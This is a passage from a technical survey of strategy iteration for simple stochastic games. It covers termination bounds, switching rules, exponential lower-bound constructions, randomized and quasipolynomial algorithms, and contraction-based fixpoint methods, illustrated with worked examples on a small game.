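The same construction works with several sinks. In the small game, it adds the sinks first, then r, then x through r, and finally m. Max therefore starts by moving from x to r, which is already optimal. Starting with a proper strategy also lets a program skip the separate graph search in every round, because once the program has fixed the nodes with game value 0, the evaluation of each proper strategy has only one fixpoint. Baldan and colleagues allow any starting strategy, including the one that moves from x to m, but need that search.

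When players move simultaneously, the iteration may never halt, because the game's values can be irrational and Max may have no optimal strategy. The computed values still converge to the game's values. Each round raises the values at least as much as a step of value iteration would, so after k rounds they are at least as high as after k steps of value iteration from below.

### Choosing a direction

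If we interrupt a run from below, the last evaluation gives lower bounds on the values and a strategy with which Max can secure them. A run from above gives upper bounds and a strategy with which Min can enforce them. To find out whether Max can get more than 1/2 from some node, we can stop a run from below with the answer yes as soon as the lower bound there exceeds 1/2, or a run from above with the answer no as soon as the upper bound there is 1/2 or less.

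Both kinds of bound are easy to check without the strategy. One application of V is enough to check an upper bound. For a lower bound a = μV_σ, the post-fixpoint test for V always succeeds. At any Max node where V leaves the number unchanged, σ(v) is one of the best successors, so a set that remained after the test for V would also remain after the test for V_σ. No such set exists, because a is the least fixpoint of V_σ.

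Iterating from above requires a graph search for the decrease set, and iterating from below requires one for the nodes with payoff 0. Both searches are fast, and the extra evaluation after each correction from above takes longer.

A run from below ends with an optimal strategy for Max, and Min can then play optimally by moving to any successor with the smallest value. After a run from above, moving to any successor with the largest value may lead Max into a loop, but the final test can be used to choose a successor that avoids this. The test ends with an empty decrease set, so it has deleted every Max node with a positive value, each time because some best successor was already outside the set. If Max's strategy σ always moves to that successor, the same deletions empty the decrease set for V_σ, which proves that σ is optimal.

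The maximum number of evaluations also depends on how many nodes each player owns. Suppose that Max owns 3 nodes and Min owns 40, and each node has two successors. Max then has 8 strategies and Min has 2⁴⁰, about 10¹². From below, the values rise in every round, so no strategy can recur and the run takes at most 8 evaluations. From above, the corresponding limit of 2⁴⁰ is too large to be useful in practice, although a real run may be far shorter. If Max owns no nodes, a single evaluation from below solves the game.

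Baldan and colleagues therefore suggest improving the strategy of the player who has fewer strategies, but add that this usually makes each evaluation take more computation. When Max's choices at the 3 nodes are fixed, solving each linear program still involves finding the best choices at Min's 40 nodes. Fixing Min's choices instead would leave only 3 choices to make, and even trying all 8 combinations would require solving only 8 systems of linear equations.

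## Why the iteration stops, and how many rounds it takes

The limit of 8 evaluations for a player with three binary nodes is the number of strategies that player has. Each strategy σ has exactly one list of values, μV_σ. In iteration from below, each round that switches a choice raises the values at the switched nodes and lowers none. A strategy that came back in a later round would therefore have two different lists of values, which is impossible. So a run never repeats a strategy, and it evaluates at most as many strategies as Max has. Max's strategies number the product of the successor counts at Max's nodes, which is 2ⁿ for n nodes with two successors each.

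In iteration from above, the lists fall instead. The same counting argument covers corrections, because each correction also lowers the next evaluation. Baldan and colleagues conclude that every round, with or without a correction, produces a strategy that Min has not used before. If Min has n binary nodes, the run needs at most 2ⁿ evaluations and 2ⁿ − 1 corrections. For the game with two loops, these limits are four and three, and the run shown earlier took three evaluations and two corrections.

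Rising values alone do not guarantee that a run ends, because a bounded rising sequence of real numbers can take infinitely many values as it approaches its limit. In the game m = min(x, 4/5), x = max(m, r), r = m/2 + 1/10, value iteration from below keeps raising m but never reaches the limit, 1/5. Strategy iteration has only finitely many strategies to move through. This game has two, and m jumps from 0 to 1/5 in one round.

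### Short runs always exist

A run that made the right switches would take far fewer than 2ⁿ rounds. Suppose we knew an optimal strategy σ* and switched only to its moves. As long as the current strategy σ is not optimal, at least one such switch is an improvement. To see this, delete every Max move that neither σ nor σ* uses. In the smaller game, σ is still not optimal, so some node has an improving switch, and that switch must be to σ*'s move. Each node switches at most once, so n switches are enough. Friedmann proves the corresponding fact for parity games, a related class without chance moves, and credits it to a thesis by Vöge.

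We do not know σ*, so we use a *switching rule* to choose switches based on the current values. The most common rule switches every node that has a better successor. Some rules switch one node at a time, as the simplex method for linear programs exchanges one element of its solution at a time. Others choose switches at random.

Switching every improvable node at once does not always increase the values the most. In the earlier example, Max's initial strategy moves from v to u and from u to the 1/10 sink. Switching both nodes gives v the value 1/2, but switching only u gives v the value 9/10, because v still leads to u, whose value is now 9/10.

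### Switching every improvable node

When all n Max nodes are binary, switching every improvable node takes at most on the order of 2ⁿ/n rounds. Tripathi, Valkanova and Kumar proved this bound by counting the strategies that a run skips. *A Recursive Algorithm for Solving Simple Stochastic Games* (Badin de Montjoye, 2021) extends their argument.

The *switch set* of σ is the set of Max nodes where σ could switch to a better successor. If we delete the moves that σ does not use at these nodes, no improving switch remains. So σ is the best of all strategies that agree with σ on its switch set.

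It follows that two strategies σ and σ' in the same run never have the same switch set S. If they made the same choices on S, each would be the best strategy with those choices, so they would have equal values, which cannot happen within a run. If they differ somewhere on S, let σ'' choose like σ on S and like σ' elsewhere. Every node has only two successors, so σ'' differs from σ' only by improving switches and is strictly better than σ'. Since σ'' agrees with σ on S, σ is at least as good as σ'' and therefore strictly better than σ'. The same argument with σ and σ' exchanged shows that σ' is strictly better than σ, a contradiction.

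The other half of the count covers the strategies that a full switch skips. If the switch set has s nodes, at least s − 1 other strategies are better than the old strategy and no better than the new one. The run never visits them, because the values rise in every round.

This is easy to check for two nodes x and y if we allow only the old and new choices there and keep all other choices fixed. After the double switch, switching back cannot be an improvement at both nodes, since the switch set would then be the same as before. Suppose switching back is not an improvement at y. Then the double switch is the best strategy with the new choice at x, so it is at least as good as switching x alone.

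A round whose switch set has at least n/3 nodes therefore uses up at least n/3 strategies, so there are at most 3 · 2ⁿ/n such rounds. Each remaining round has a different switch set, with fewer than n/3 nodes. There are fewer than 2^(0.92n) such sets, which is negligible compared with 2ⁿ/n when n is large.

This improves on trying every strategy only by a factor proportional to n. Badin de Montjoye uses recursion to get a better bound. One algorithm picks two Max nodes, fixes a choice at each, solves the game for the remaining n − 2 nodes, improves the two choices and repeats. At least one of the four possible pairs of choices never occurs. If both nodes are improvable at the start, switching both at once skips a pair. If one of them is not, changing that node alone gives a pair no better than the start, and the algorithm never reaches that pair because the values rise at every step. The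 algorithm therefore solves at most three games with n − 2 nodes, which gives a bound of 3^(n/2), about 1.73ⁿ. A second algorithm lowers this to φⁿ, where φ = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.62 is the golden ratio. Neither algorithm needs a stopping game.

### Removing a random move

Random choices give a much better bound. Kalai, and independently Matoušek, Sharir and Welzl, introduced randomized versions of the simplex method in 1992, and Ludwig adapted the idea to binary simple stochastic games in 1995. Halman showed in *Strongly subexponential algorithms for Simple Stochastic Games, Parity Games, Mean Payoff Games* that simple stochastic games belong to the class of problems that Sharir and Welzl's method can solve. This gave the first strongly subexponential algorithm for games whose nodes may have more than two successors. "Strongly" means that the bound does not depend on how many digits the numbers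 have.

Zwick (2026), in *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm*, describes the resulting algorithm in a few lines:

1. Start with any strategy σ of Max. If no node offers another move, return σ.
2. Choose at random a move that σ does not use, and delete it.
3. Solve the smaller game by the same method, starting from σ.
4. Put the move back. If it does not improve the strategy from step 3, return that strategy.
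5. Otherwise switch to the move, and solve the whole game by the same method from the new strategy.

Much of the original problem has usually been settled before the second recursive call, although that call seems to require as much work as the original problem. To see why, we can put all strategies in a single order in which every improvement moves up. For each move that σ does not use, we find the best strategy that avoids it, and we sort the moves by these strategies, from worst to best. If the algorithm deleted the i-th move in this list and then had to switch to it, the new strategy is better than every strategy that avoids any of the first i moves. The new strategy and every later one must therefore use all i moves. These moves belong to i different nodes, since a strategy makes one choice per node. The choices at these nodes are now final, although the algorithm does not identify which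 nodes they are.

In a binary game, deleting a move also leaves its node with only one choice. If F(n) bounds the expected number of strategies visited with n nodes, then

F(n) = F(n − 1) + (F(n − 1) + F(n − 2) + … + F(0)) / n, with F(0) = 1.

The first term comes from step 3 and the average from step 5, where each i from 1 to n is equally likely. The solution is smaller than e^(2√n). For 50 binary nodes, the bounds so far compare as follows, leaving out constant and polynomial factors:

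| Method | Bound | 50 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Any switching rule | 2ⁿ | 1.1 · 10¹⁵ |
| Switching every improvable node | 2ⁿ/n | 2.3 · 10¹³ |
| Recursion on pairs of nodes | 3^(n/2) | 8.5 · 10¹¹ |
| Recursion with the golden ratio | φⁿ | 2.8 · 10¹⁰ |
| Removing random moves, on average | e^(2√n) | 1.4 · 10⁶ |

The average in the last row is over the algorithm's random choices, not over games, so it holds even for the worst game. A run could still visit every strategy, but the probability is tiny.

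Zwick's new result covers nodes with more than two successors. If Max has m moves in total, the expected number of steps is at most e^(2√(m − n)). For 50 nodes with three successors each, this is about 5 · 10⁸, compared with 7 · 10²³ strategies. When nodes have many successors, a sharper bound has an exponent of order √(n ln(m/n)). The older analysis had ln(m/√n) in place of ln(m/n), which left an unnecessary logarithm in the exponent even when each node had only a few moves. Hansen and Zwick had reached the sharper bound in 2015 with a much more complicated algorithm. In July 2026, Zwick described random removal as the fastest known general method for these games.

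### Games with few averaging nodes

All these bounds grow with the number of Max's choices. If a game has few averaging nodes, a different count gives a better bound that holds for every switching rule.

Suppose the sinks have value 0 or 1 and the probabilities at each averaging node are fractions with a common denominator of at most q. Once both players have fixed their strategies, the token moves from any player's node along a fixed path until it reaches an averaging node or a sink, or gets stuck in a loop. So with k averaging nodes, k linear equations determine all the values. Clearing denominators makes the coefficients integers, and Cramer's rule then gives all the values as fractions with the same determinant as denominator. Auger and colleagues prove that this denominator is at most qᵏ, so two different values in the same evaluation differ by at least 1/qᵏ.

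At a switched node, the new value is at least the old value of the new successor. Each switch therefore raises a Max node's value by at least 1/qᵏ. Since the values of the n Max nodes lie between 0 and 1, the run ends after at most n · qᵏ rounds. With 50 Max nodes and 10 fair coin flips, the bound is 51,200 rounds.

The count also works from above, with n as the number of Min nodes. An ordinary switch lowers the value of some Min node by at least 1/qᵏ. The amount δ in a correction is either a value or the difference between two values from the same evaluation, so it is also at least 1/qᵏ. The decrease set always contains a Min node, because evaluating τ already gives the right values on any loop without one.

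If the probabilities have many digits, q is enormous and this limit is useless. *Solving Simple Stochastic Games with Few Random Vertices* (Gimbert and Horn, 2007) avoids this problem by using the order of the values instead of their size. If we know how the averaging nodes and sinks rank, we can find the players' best moves by a graph search. We start with the highest-ranked averaging node or sink and collect every node from which Max can force the token there, adding a Max node once one of its successors is in the set and a Min node once all of its successors are. We then do the same for the next in rank, and so on.

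In the small game, r ranks between the two sinks, because its value is the average of 1/5 and the value of m, which is at most 4/5. Max can't force the token to the 4/5 sink from anywhere. When the search continues with r, it adds x, because x's successor r is in the set, and then m, because both of m's successors, x and the 4/5 sink, are in the set. So Max moves from x to r and Min moves from m to x, and these strategies are optimal.

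With k averaging nodes there are k! rankings. Gimbert and Horn's first algorithm tries them all and needs no linear programming, while their second starts from one ranking and improves it step by step, as strategy iteration does. Auger and colleagues' generic procedure yields a class of algorithms that take at most k! rounds. If we redirect every edge into an averaging node to a sink with that node's current value, the remaining game has no chance moves, and its solution depends only on the ranking. The values rise in every round, so no ranking can recur.

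For k = 10 averaging nodes, k! is about 3.6 million, while 2ᵏ is only 1,024. The k! bound holds for any probabilities. For fair coins, *Solving simple stochastic games with few coin toss positions* (2011) had already shown that a version of strategy iteration by Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger finishes in time 2ᵏ times a polynomial. The paper on Bland's rule by Auger and colleagues also achieves an expected time polynomial in 2ᵏ for arbitrary probabilities, by searching through the rankings at random. That time grows only polynomially with the number of digits in the probabilities.

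The proofs of these bounds do not assume a stopping game. This matters because the usual way to turn a game with n Max nodes and k averaging nodes into a stopping game adds on the order of nk averaging nodes. Auger and colleagues calculate that a bound of 2ᵏ would then become one with an exponent of order nk². For 50 Max nodes and 10 averaging nodes, the exponent would rise from 10 to about 5,000.

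### A game that counts in binary

For a long time, no one knew a game on which switching every improvable node took more than a linear number of rounds. Friedmann then constructed a family of parity games on which it takes exponentially many. In a parity game, a token moves forever through a graph with numbered nodes, and one player wins if the largest number the token visits infinitely often is even.

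The construction makes strategy iteration count in binary. Each bit has its own group of nodes, and the player's choices there encode a 0 or a 1. The run starts at 000…0 and passes through every number up to 111…1. Each additional bit therefore doubles the length of the run but adds only a fixed number of nodes.

When the count goes from 011 to 100, two bits return to 0, but the values must not fall. Each bit must therefore be worth more than all the lower ones together, just as the third binary digit is worth 4 and the two below it only 2 + 1. Changing any 0 to a 1 is also an improvement, so a rule that makes every improving switch would normally set all the bits at once. The game therefore has to delay each bit until all the lower ones are 1.

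Known reductions turn parity games into games with average rewards, then into games with discounted rewards, and finally into simple stochastic games. The last step turns the discount into a chance of ending the game at every move, so the result is a stopping game. A reduction preserves the solution but need not preserve the number of rounds, since different values might lead to different switches. Friedmann proves that on these games the switches correspond at every stage, so the exponential lower bound also holds for simple stochastic games.

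Choosing the switches more cleverly has not removed the problem. Friedmann's paper adapts the construction to a rule by Schewe that finds the best combination of improving switches in each round. Friedmann's doctoral thesis proves lower bounds that exceed every polynomial for several random rules, including one that makes a single random improving switch and one that makes each available switch with probability 1/2. It also covers Zadeh's rule, which chooses switches based on how often the run has used them. *An exponential lower bound for Cunningham's rule* (2013) covers a rule that goes through the possible switches in a fixed cyclic order.

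Predicting a run of strategy iteration can be as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. *The Complexity of All-switches Strategy Improvement* (2015) shows that deciding whether a run ever switches to a given edge is PSPACE-complete. The proof uses two binary counters as clocks to make strategy iteration carry out other computations. The result also holds for simple stochastic games.

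The counter does not need an opponent or chance moves. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, build one for a single player who collects discounted rewards on a graph with at most two moves per node. One group of rewards gives the bits their place values, and another makes certain comparisons between moves depend on whether all the lower bits are 1. In the basic version, d bits need 118d + 9 nodes. With 10 bits, the run takes about as many rounds as there are nodes, but with 20 bits it takes over a million rounds on 2,369 nodes. The number of rounds exceeds every polynomial even when all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 88.

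On the same problems, Dantzig's rule takes only polynomially many rounds. Each round makes only the switch with the largest immediate gain anywhere in the graph, then evaluates again. Post and Ye proved in 2015 that the rule is strongly polynomial whatever the discount. Zhong and Ye call the difference a "price" of anarchy, because switching everything means taking the best move at each node without regard to the others.

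In two-player simple stochastic games, a single round of strategy iteration can take exponential time if the program uses policy iteration to find the opponent's best reply.

### Discounts and other special cases

With a fixed discount, counting to large numbers becomes impossible. Suppose that a reward one move later is worth only γ times as much, for some γ < 1. Hansen and colleagues prove that strategy iteration then ends after at most

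O( m/(1 − γ) · log(n/(1 − γ)) )

rounds, where n is the number of nodes and m the number of moves. Each round reduces the distance to the optimal values by at least a factor of γ. After about log(n/(1 − γ))/(1 − γ) rounds, at least one move has become so clearly inferior that no later strategy uses it, and this can happen at most m times. Ye had earlier proved a bound larger by a factor of n for one player. Hansen and colleagues removed that factor and extended the result to two players, which gave the first strongly polynomial algorithm for these games when γ is constant.

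Zhong and Ye's result is consistent with this because their discount factor γ depends on the size of the graph. For N nodes, γ is so close to 1 that 1/(1 − γ) exceeds 4ᴺ, which makes the bound exponential.

Simple stochastic games have no discount, and adding one can change their values greatly. In the version of the small game where the token moves from r to the 1/5 sink with probability one in a million, the true value of r is 1/5. With γ = 0.99 it drops below 0.00001, because the token typically goes round the loop a million times before it reaches the sink. Keeping the values nearly right would require a γ so close to 1 that the bound would be too large to be useful.

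Other results from 2026 restrict the graph or the rewards instead. Mei, Sun and Ye (2026), in *The Simple Strategy-Iteration Method is Strongly Polynomial*, study discounted games without chance moves in which a cycle may contain moves of either player but not both. Their bound is O(n⁶m⁴ log⁴ n) single switches, whatever the discount, and the method can be run without checking whether the graph has this property. For ten nodes with two moves each, n⁶m⁴ is 1.6 · 10¹¹, while the players have only 1,024 pairs of strategies. The bound therefore limits how the number of switches grows with the size of the game, but it is not useful for small games. The condition on cycles also excludes loops like the one between m and x, which cause most of the difficulty in simple stochastic games.

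*Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) shows that variants of strategy iteration take polynomial time on average when a little random noise is added to the rewards, even if an adversary chooses the graph and the original rewards. This suggests that long counting runs depend on finely tuned rewards. The result does not extend to stochastic games, because an earlier lower bound shows that with chance moves, policy iteration can take more than polynomial time despite the noise, even for one player.

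### Switching both players at once

So far, one player has always switched while the other replied optimally. Computing a best reply in each round and then discarding it seems wasteful, and in 1969 Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed updating both strategies together. Each round then evaluates the current pair of strategies and lets both players switch.

The small game shows what can go wrong when both players switch at once. Suppose that Max moves from x to r and Min moves from m to the 4/5 sink. The values are 4/5 at m and 1/2 at x and r. Max prefers m to r and switches at x, while Min prefers x to the sink and switches at m. Either switch alone would help the player who makes it, but together they keep the token moving between m and x forever, and Max's payoff from both nodes falls to 0. The run recovers in the next round, when Max switches back to r, but the proof that no strategy recurs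 no longer works, because the values can now move in either direction.

In other games the run never recovers. *Smoothing Policy Iteration for Zero-sum Markov Games* (2022) gives an example with a single state in which both players choose one of two moves at the same time. Min wants the total v to be low and Max wants it to be high. From the published values we can work out what each pair of moves gives, as an immediate payoff plus a fixed fraction of the current estimate of v:

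| Min's move | Max's move | Result | If v = −12 | If v = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −3 + 3v/4 | −12 | −6 |
| 1 | 2 | −6 + v/4 | −9 | −7 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 + 3v/4 | −11 | −5 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 + 3v/4 | −10 | −4 |

If both players start with move 1, the total is −12. With this estimate, move 2 guarantees Min at most −10, compared with −9 for move 1, and guarantees Max at least −10, compared with −12 for move 1. So both switch to move 2, which changes the total to −4. Now move 1 has the better guarantee for both, −6 in each case, and they switch back. The estimate alternates between −12 and −4 forever. The true value is −8, with move 1 for Min and move 2 for Max, a combination that never occurs in the run.

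Such cycles can occur even when the players take turns. *Symmetric Strategy Improvement* (Schewe, Trivedi and Varghese, 2015) reports that Condon found them when each player adopts the best reply to the other's previous strategy. *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) attributes the failure to the improvement step, which combines a maximum with a minimum. A step with only one of them could move the values in only one direction.

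Schewe and colleagues repair the method by keeping two evaluations, one of Max's strategy against Min's best reply and one of Min's strategy against Max's best reply. Max makes a switch only if it improves Max's evaluation and agrees with the best reply to Min's current strategy. Min does the same with the roles reversed. Max's values then only rise and Min's only fall, so the run must end. The proof that it ends at the right values requires that a player with no improving switch is already playing optimally. In simple stochastic games this always holds for Max, but it may fail for Min unless the game is stopping.

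The repaired method can need exponentially many rounds, although its speed on Friedmann's games had raised hopes that it might always be fast. *The Worst-Case Complexity of Symmetric Strategy Improvement* (2023) constructs parity games on which it needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 3 rounds, where the number of nodes grows in proportion to n.

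## How hard the games are to solve, and algorithms that bound the value from both sides

Friedmann's counting games show that strategy iteration can take exponentially many rounds. They do not show that simple stochastic games are hard, because a different method may solve the same games quickly. Linear programming is a precedent. As Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra note in *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Programming*, researchers used parity games to construct linear programs on which several versions of the simplex method take exponentially many steps. But Khachiyan's ellipsoid method solves every linear program in polynomial time.

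### Strategies as certificates

Deciding whether a given node is worth at least 1/2 is in both NP and coNP, because an optimal strategy is a short certificate for either answer. If the answer is yes, the certificate is Max's optimal strategy σ, since μV_σ can be computed in polynomial time and is at least 1/2 at the node. If the answer is no, the certificate is Min's optimal strategy τ, since μV_τ can also be computed in polynomial time and is below 1/2 at the node. The difficulty is in finding these strategies. In the game m = min(x, 4/5), x = max(m, r), r = m/2 + 1/10, the node x is worth less than 1/2, and the certificate is Min's move from m to x, under which Max gets only 1/5.

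A problem in both NP and coNP cannot be among the hardest problems in NP unless the two classes are equal, which few researchers believe. Linear programming was known to be in both classes before anyone found a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

The games have a unique certificate, even though a node may have several optimal strategies. For a number β slightly below 1, the equation a = β · V(a) has exactly one solution, which can be checked by applying V once. If β is close enough to 1, the solution is close enough to the true values to decide the question. Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026), in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points*, call this the simplest proof that the games are in UP ∩ coUP, the class of problems where yes and no answers each have a unique certificate.

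### Games of the same difficulty

Andersson and Miltersen proved in 2009 that simple stochastic games are as hard to solve as turn-based stochastic games with parity, mean-payoff or discounted objectives, which look more general. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of these games would give one for all the others. For discounted games, this holds when the discount factor is part of the input and so can be extremely close to 1. With a fixed discount factor, strategy iteration is already fast.

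We can test whether a node is worth at least 1/2 by turning the game into a mean-payoff game with a rewarded loop at each sink, as before, and subtracting 1/2 from every reward. In the small game, the loops at the sinks then have rewards 3/10 and −3/10, and every other move has reward −1/2. This lowers the average reward of every play by 1/2, including the endless play between m and x, so a node is worth at least 1/2 exactly when its new value is at least 0. The new value at x is −3/10, so x is worth less than 1/2. Repeating the test with other thresholds narrows down the value by binary search. Since the values are fractions whose denominators have a bounded number of digits, polynomially many tests determine them.

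Bodirsky and colleagues connect the games to a problem from optimisation. In a stopping game, V has a single fixpoint, so a node is worth at least 1/2 exactly when some post-fixpoint a has a number of at least 1/2 there. At a Max node v, this requires a(v) to be at most the *maximum* of its successors' numbers, which linear inequalities cannot express. The way round this is to pick a large base b and work with X(v) = b^a(v) instead:

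- at a Min node, X(v) is at most each X(w);
- at a Max node, X(v) is at most the *sum* of all X(w);
- at a fair coin flip between w and w', X(v)² is at most X(w) · X(w').

The sum slightly overstates the maximum. With two successors and b = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the error in a(v) is at most 1/1000. All three conditions can be written as a *semidefinite program*, a generalisation of a linear program that constrains whole matrices. For exact answers, b has to be so large that writing out the numbers would take exponential space, so Bodirsky and colleagues define them indirectly, through short chains of further constraints. A polynomial-time algorithm for semidefinite feasibility would therefore also solve the games in polynomial time, but a fast algorithm for the games does not yield one for semidefinite programs.

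### Searching for the fixpoint of a contraction

The 2026 algorithms that changed what is known about solving these games mostly work on the equation a = β · V(a). The function f = βV is a *contraction*, meaning that if two assignments differ by at most D at every node, their images under f differ by at most βD.

The longer plays can last, the closer β must be to 1. Suppose the game has n nodes and every probability is at least 1/q. With both strategies fixed, a token that can still reach a sink does so within n moves with probability at least 1/qⁿ. On average, it therefore takes at most n · qⁿ moves to reach either a sink or a region from which no sink can be reached. Choosing 1 − β = ε/(2n · qⁿ) then changes no value by more than ε. For 20 nodes, fair coins and an ε of one millionth, 1 − β is about 2.4 · 10⁻¹⁴. The standard bound for applying f repeatedly is proportional to 1/(1 − β), which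 here gives about 6 · 10¹⁴ steps. But 1 − β has only a few dozen binary digits, so an algorithm whose running time grew with the number of digits would be fast.

Such an algorithm has to get more information from each evaluation of f. At an assignment a, the difference between f(a) and a gives a direction for every node, up or down, but most of these directions are unreliable. In the small game, with β close enough to 1 to ignore, the fixpoint is near 0.2 at all three nodes. V maps the assignment (m, x, r) = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.5, 0.35). This moves m down toward its correct value, but it moves x up, away from its correct value, and moves r up although it was already correct.

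The direction in which f moves a node's value is certain to be correct only at the node farthest from the fixpoint. If the value at node m is too high by D and no other node is off by more, then applying f leaves it too high by at most βD, so the value falls. But the farthest node is unknown while the algorithm is running.

Chen, Li and Yannakakis had already shown that this information is enough in principle. Their earlier algorithms find an approximate fixpoint in d dimensions after a number of evaluations of f proportional to d² · log(1/ε), later improved to d · log(1/ε). But the algorithms took exponential time to choose where to evaluate f next.

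Feodorov and Haslebacher (2026) used a theorem by Chen and colleagues to reduce the computation to subexponential time. The theorem splits the coordinates into two blocks. An outer search chooses values for one block. An inner search holds these fixed and finds values for the other block that f hardly changes. The outer search then uses the value of f at the combined point as the answer to its query.

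If two proposals differ by at most D, their answers must also differ by at most D, because the outer search relies on the answers coming from a single non-expansive function. Chen and colleagues ensure this by restricting each inner search to points whose distance from each earlier answer is at most the distance between the corresponding proposals. When distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, these restrictions are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Such boxes, unlike discs in the plane, always have a point in common if every two of them intersect, so the region left for the inner search is never empty.

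The total number of evaluations is the product of the numbers for each block. Cutting d coordinates into blocks of size s gives d/s factors, each polynomial, and the computation inside a block takes time exponential in s. The exponent of the total running time is about d/s + s, up to constants, which is smallest when s is √d. For 100 coordinates, the exponent is 20 instead of 100. For a game with n nodes, the running time is the input size to the power O(√n). This was the first deterministic subexponential algorithm for simple stochastic games, since the subexponential bound for Ludwig's algorithm held only on average over its random choices.

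Chen and colleagues later simplified the computation inside a block. Their query algorithm evaluates f at a *balanced* point of the region that may still contain a solution, and such a point is the fixpoint of an auxiliary function. They noticed that this function is non-expansive, so an older fixpoint algorithm can find the balanced point without brute force.

### Quasipolynomial algorithms

The preprint *Turn-based stochastic mean-payoff games in deterministic quasipolynomial time* (OpenAI, 5 October 2026) gives an algorithm that finds all nodes of non-negative value in a stochastic mean-payoff game, using 2^O((log b)²) bit operations on an input of b bits. By the reduction above, the algorithm also solves simple stochastic games. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists it in a group of quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games.

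Quasipolynomial growth lies between polynomial and subexponential. For an input of b = 2²⁰ bits (about a million), ignoring constants, the polynomial b³ is 2⁶⁰, the quasipolynomial 2^((log b)²) is 2⁴⁰⁰, and the subexponential 2^√b is 2¹⁰²⁴.

Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, independently obtained a quasipolynomial bound by a different method. OpenAI's algorithm uses the structure of the game, in particular that V is monotone, while theirs works for any contraction in the maximum norm, which measures distance by the largest difference in any coordinate. Their algorithm therefore also approximates the values of Shapley's discounted games, where both players move at the same time.

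Their algorithm encloses the fixpoint in a box with equal sides and shrinks the box in rounds. If the side length is D, each round moves one of the two opposite faces in each coordinate inwards by D/8, which leaves a side of 7D/8. After 104 rounds the side is below one millionth of its original length, however many coordinates there are, and the centre of the box is a good approximation of the fixpoint.

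The algorithm must not move a face past the fixpoint. For each coordinate, it computes a label, "low" or "high". The label must be right if the fixpoint is within D/8 of a face, but it can be either if the fixpoint lies further inside, since moving either face is then safe. In the small game, the box starts as the interval from 0 to 1 at each node. The fixpoint is near 0.2, so both labels are acceptable. If the label at m is "high", the lower face moves up to 0.125, which reduces the side D to 0.875 and the margin D/8 to about 0.109. The fixpoint is now within the margin of the lower face, so the next label must be "low", and the upper face moves down to about 0.891.

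Finding the labels takes nearly all of the running time. The algorithm sorts the coordinates by the box's width along each one, which may differ in the subproblems, and splits them at the median into narrow and wide ones. It fixes the wide coordinates at the centre of the box and solves for the narrow ones, then does the reverse. Each subproblem has at most half as many coordinates. The combined solutions either form an approximate fixpoint or provide labels.

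These labels are weak. They are reliable only when the fixpoint is extremely close to a face, at a distance proportional to 1 − β. Soleymani and Farina strengthen them by *boosting*, a technique from machine learning that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. The algorithm computes thin labelings for several modified boxes and takes a majority vote in each coordinate. If no consistent set of labels exists, the fixpoint must be about equally far from all faces, so the centre of the box is a solution. Altogether, finding the fixpoint to within ε takes at most

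(log(1/((1 − β)ε)))^(C · log² d)

operations and evaluations of f, where C is a constant. Since β enters only through a logarithm, the exponentially small 1 − β that the games require does no harm.

### Improving both strategies at once

The fixpoint algorithms above do not keep track of strategies. In November 2026, Lu and colleagues published a strategy iteration method that improves both players' strategies in every round. Switching the two strategies independently can fail because each player's switch may undo the other's improvement, so the method derives both switches from the solution of a single auxiliary equation.

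They start with discounted games without chance moves. A move from v to w earns Max a reward ρ(v, w), and a reward k moves later counts βᵏ times as much. Let a list the true values. For Max's current strategy σ, let L be the totals that σ guarantees against Min's best reply, and for Min's strategy τ, let U be the totals that τ concedes to Max's best reply. Then L ≤ a ≤ U. A round works as follows:

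1. Compute L and U, and let W be the largest difference U(v) − L(v). If W is 0, stop.
2. Let y = (L + U)/2 be the midpoint and let H = W/4.
3. For each move, compute the surplus s(v, w) = ρ(v, w) + β · y(w) − y(v). Find numbers u(v) between −H and H such that u(v) is the best value of s(v, w) + u(w) over the moves from v, cut off at −H and H. "Best" means the maximum at Max nodes and the minimum at Min nodes.
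4. Let z⁻ = y + u − H and z⁺ = y + u + H.
5. At each Max node with z⁻(v) > L(v), switch σ to the move that attained the maximum in step 3. At each Min node with z⁺(v) < U(v), switch τ to the move that attained the minimum. Keep all other choices.

The new guarantees L' and U' satisfy L' ≥ z⁻ and U' ≤ z⁺. Since z⁺ and z⁻ differ by 2H = W/2 at every node, the largest gap shrinks by at least half.

This example uses the loop between m and x from the small game, but replaces Max's option of moving from x to r with stopping at x for 0.2, and discounts moves between m and x by 0.9. The equations are m = min(0.9x, 0.8) and x = max(0.9m, 0.2), and the values are 0.18 at m and 0.2 at x. Max starts by moving from x to m, and Min starts by stopping at m for 0.8. Each pair in the table gives the numbers at m and x, in that order.

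| Round | L | U | W | u | z⁻ | z⁺ | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.72 | 0.8 | −0.2, −0.16 | 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.4 | Min at m, to x |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0.18, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.09, 0.1 | 0.19, 0.2 | Max at x, to stopping |
| 3 | 0.18, 0.2 | 0.18, 0.2 | 0 | | | | none |

In round 1, z⁺ is 0.4 at m, half of what Max can get against Min's current strategy, so Min switches. Switching would not yet guarantee Max an improvement, so Max waits until round 2.

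The proof that L' ≥ z⁻ resembles the ascent proof for stopping games. Let q be the larger of L and z⁻ at each node. It is enough to show that q is a post-fixpoint of the discounted operator for the new strategy σ', because the operator's only fixpoint is L' and every post-fixpoint is at most L'.

At a node where q equals L, Max has kept the old choice. Raising the numbers at other nodes from L to q cannot lower the value of that choice, so the inequality holds there. The same reasoning applies to Min nodes.

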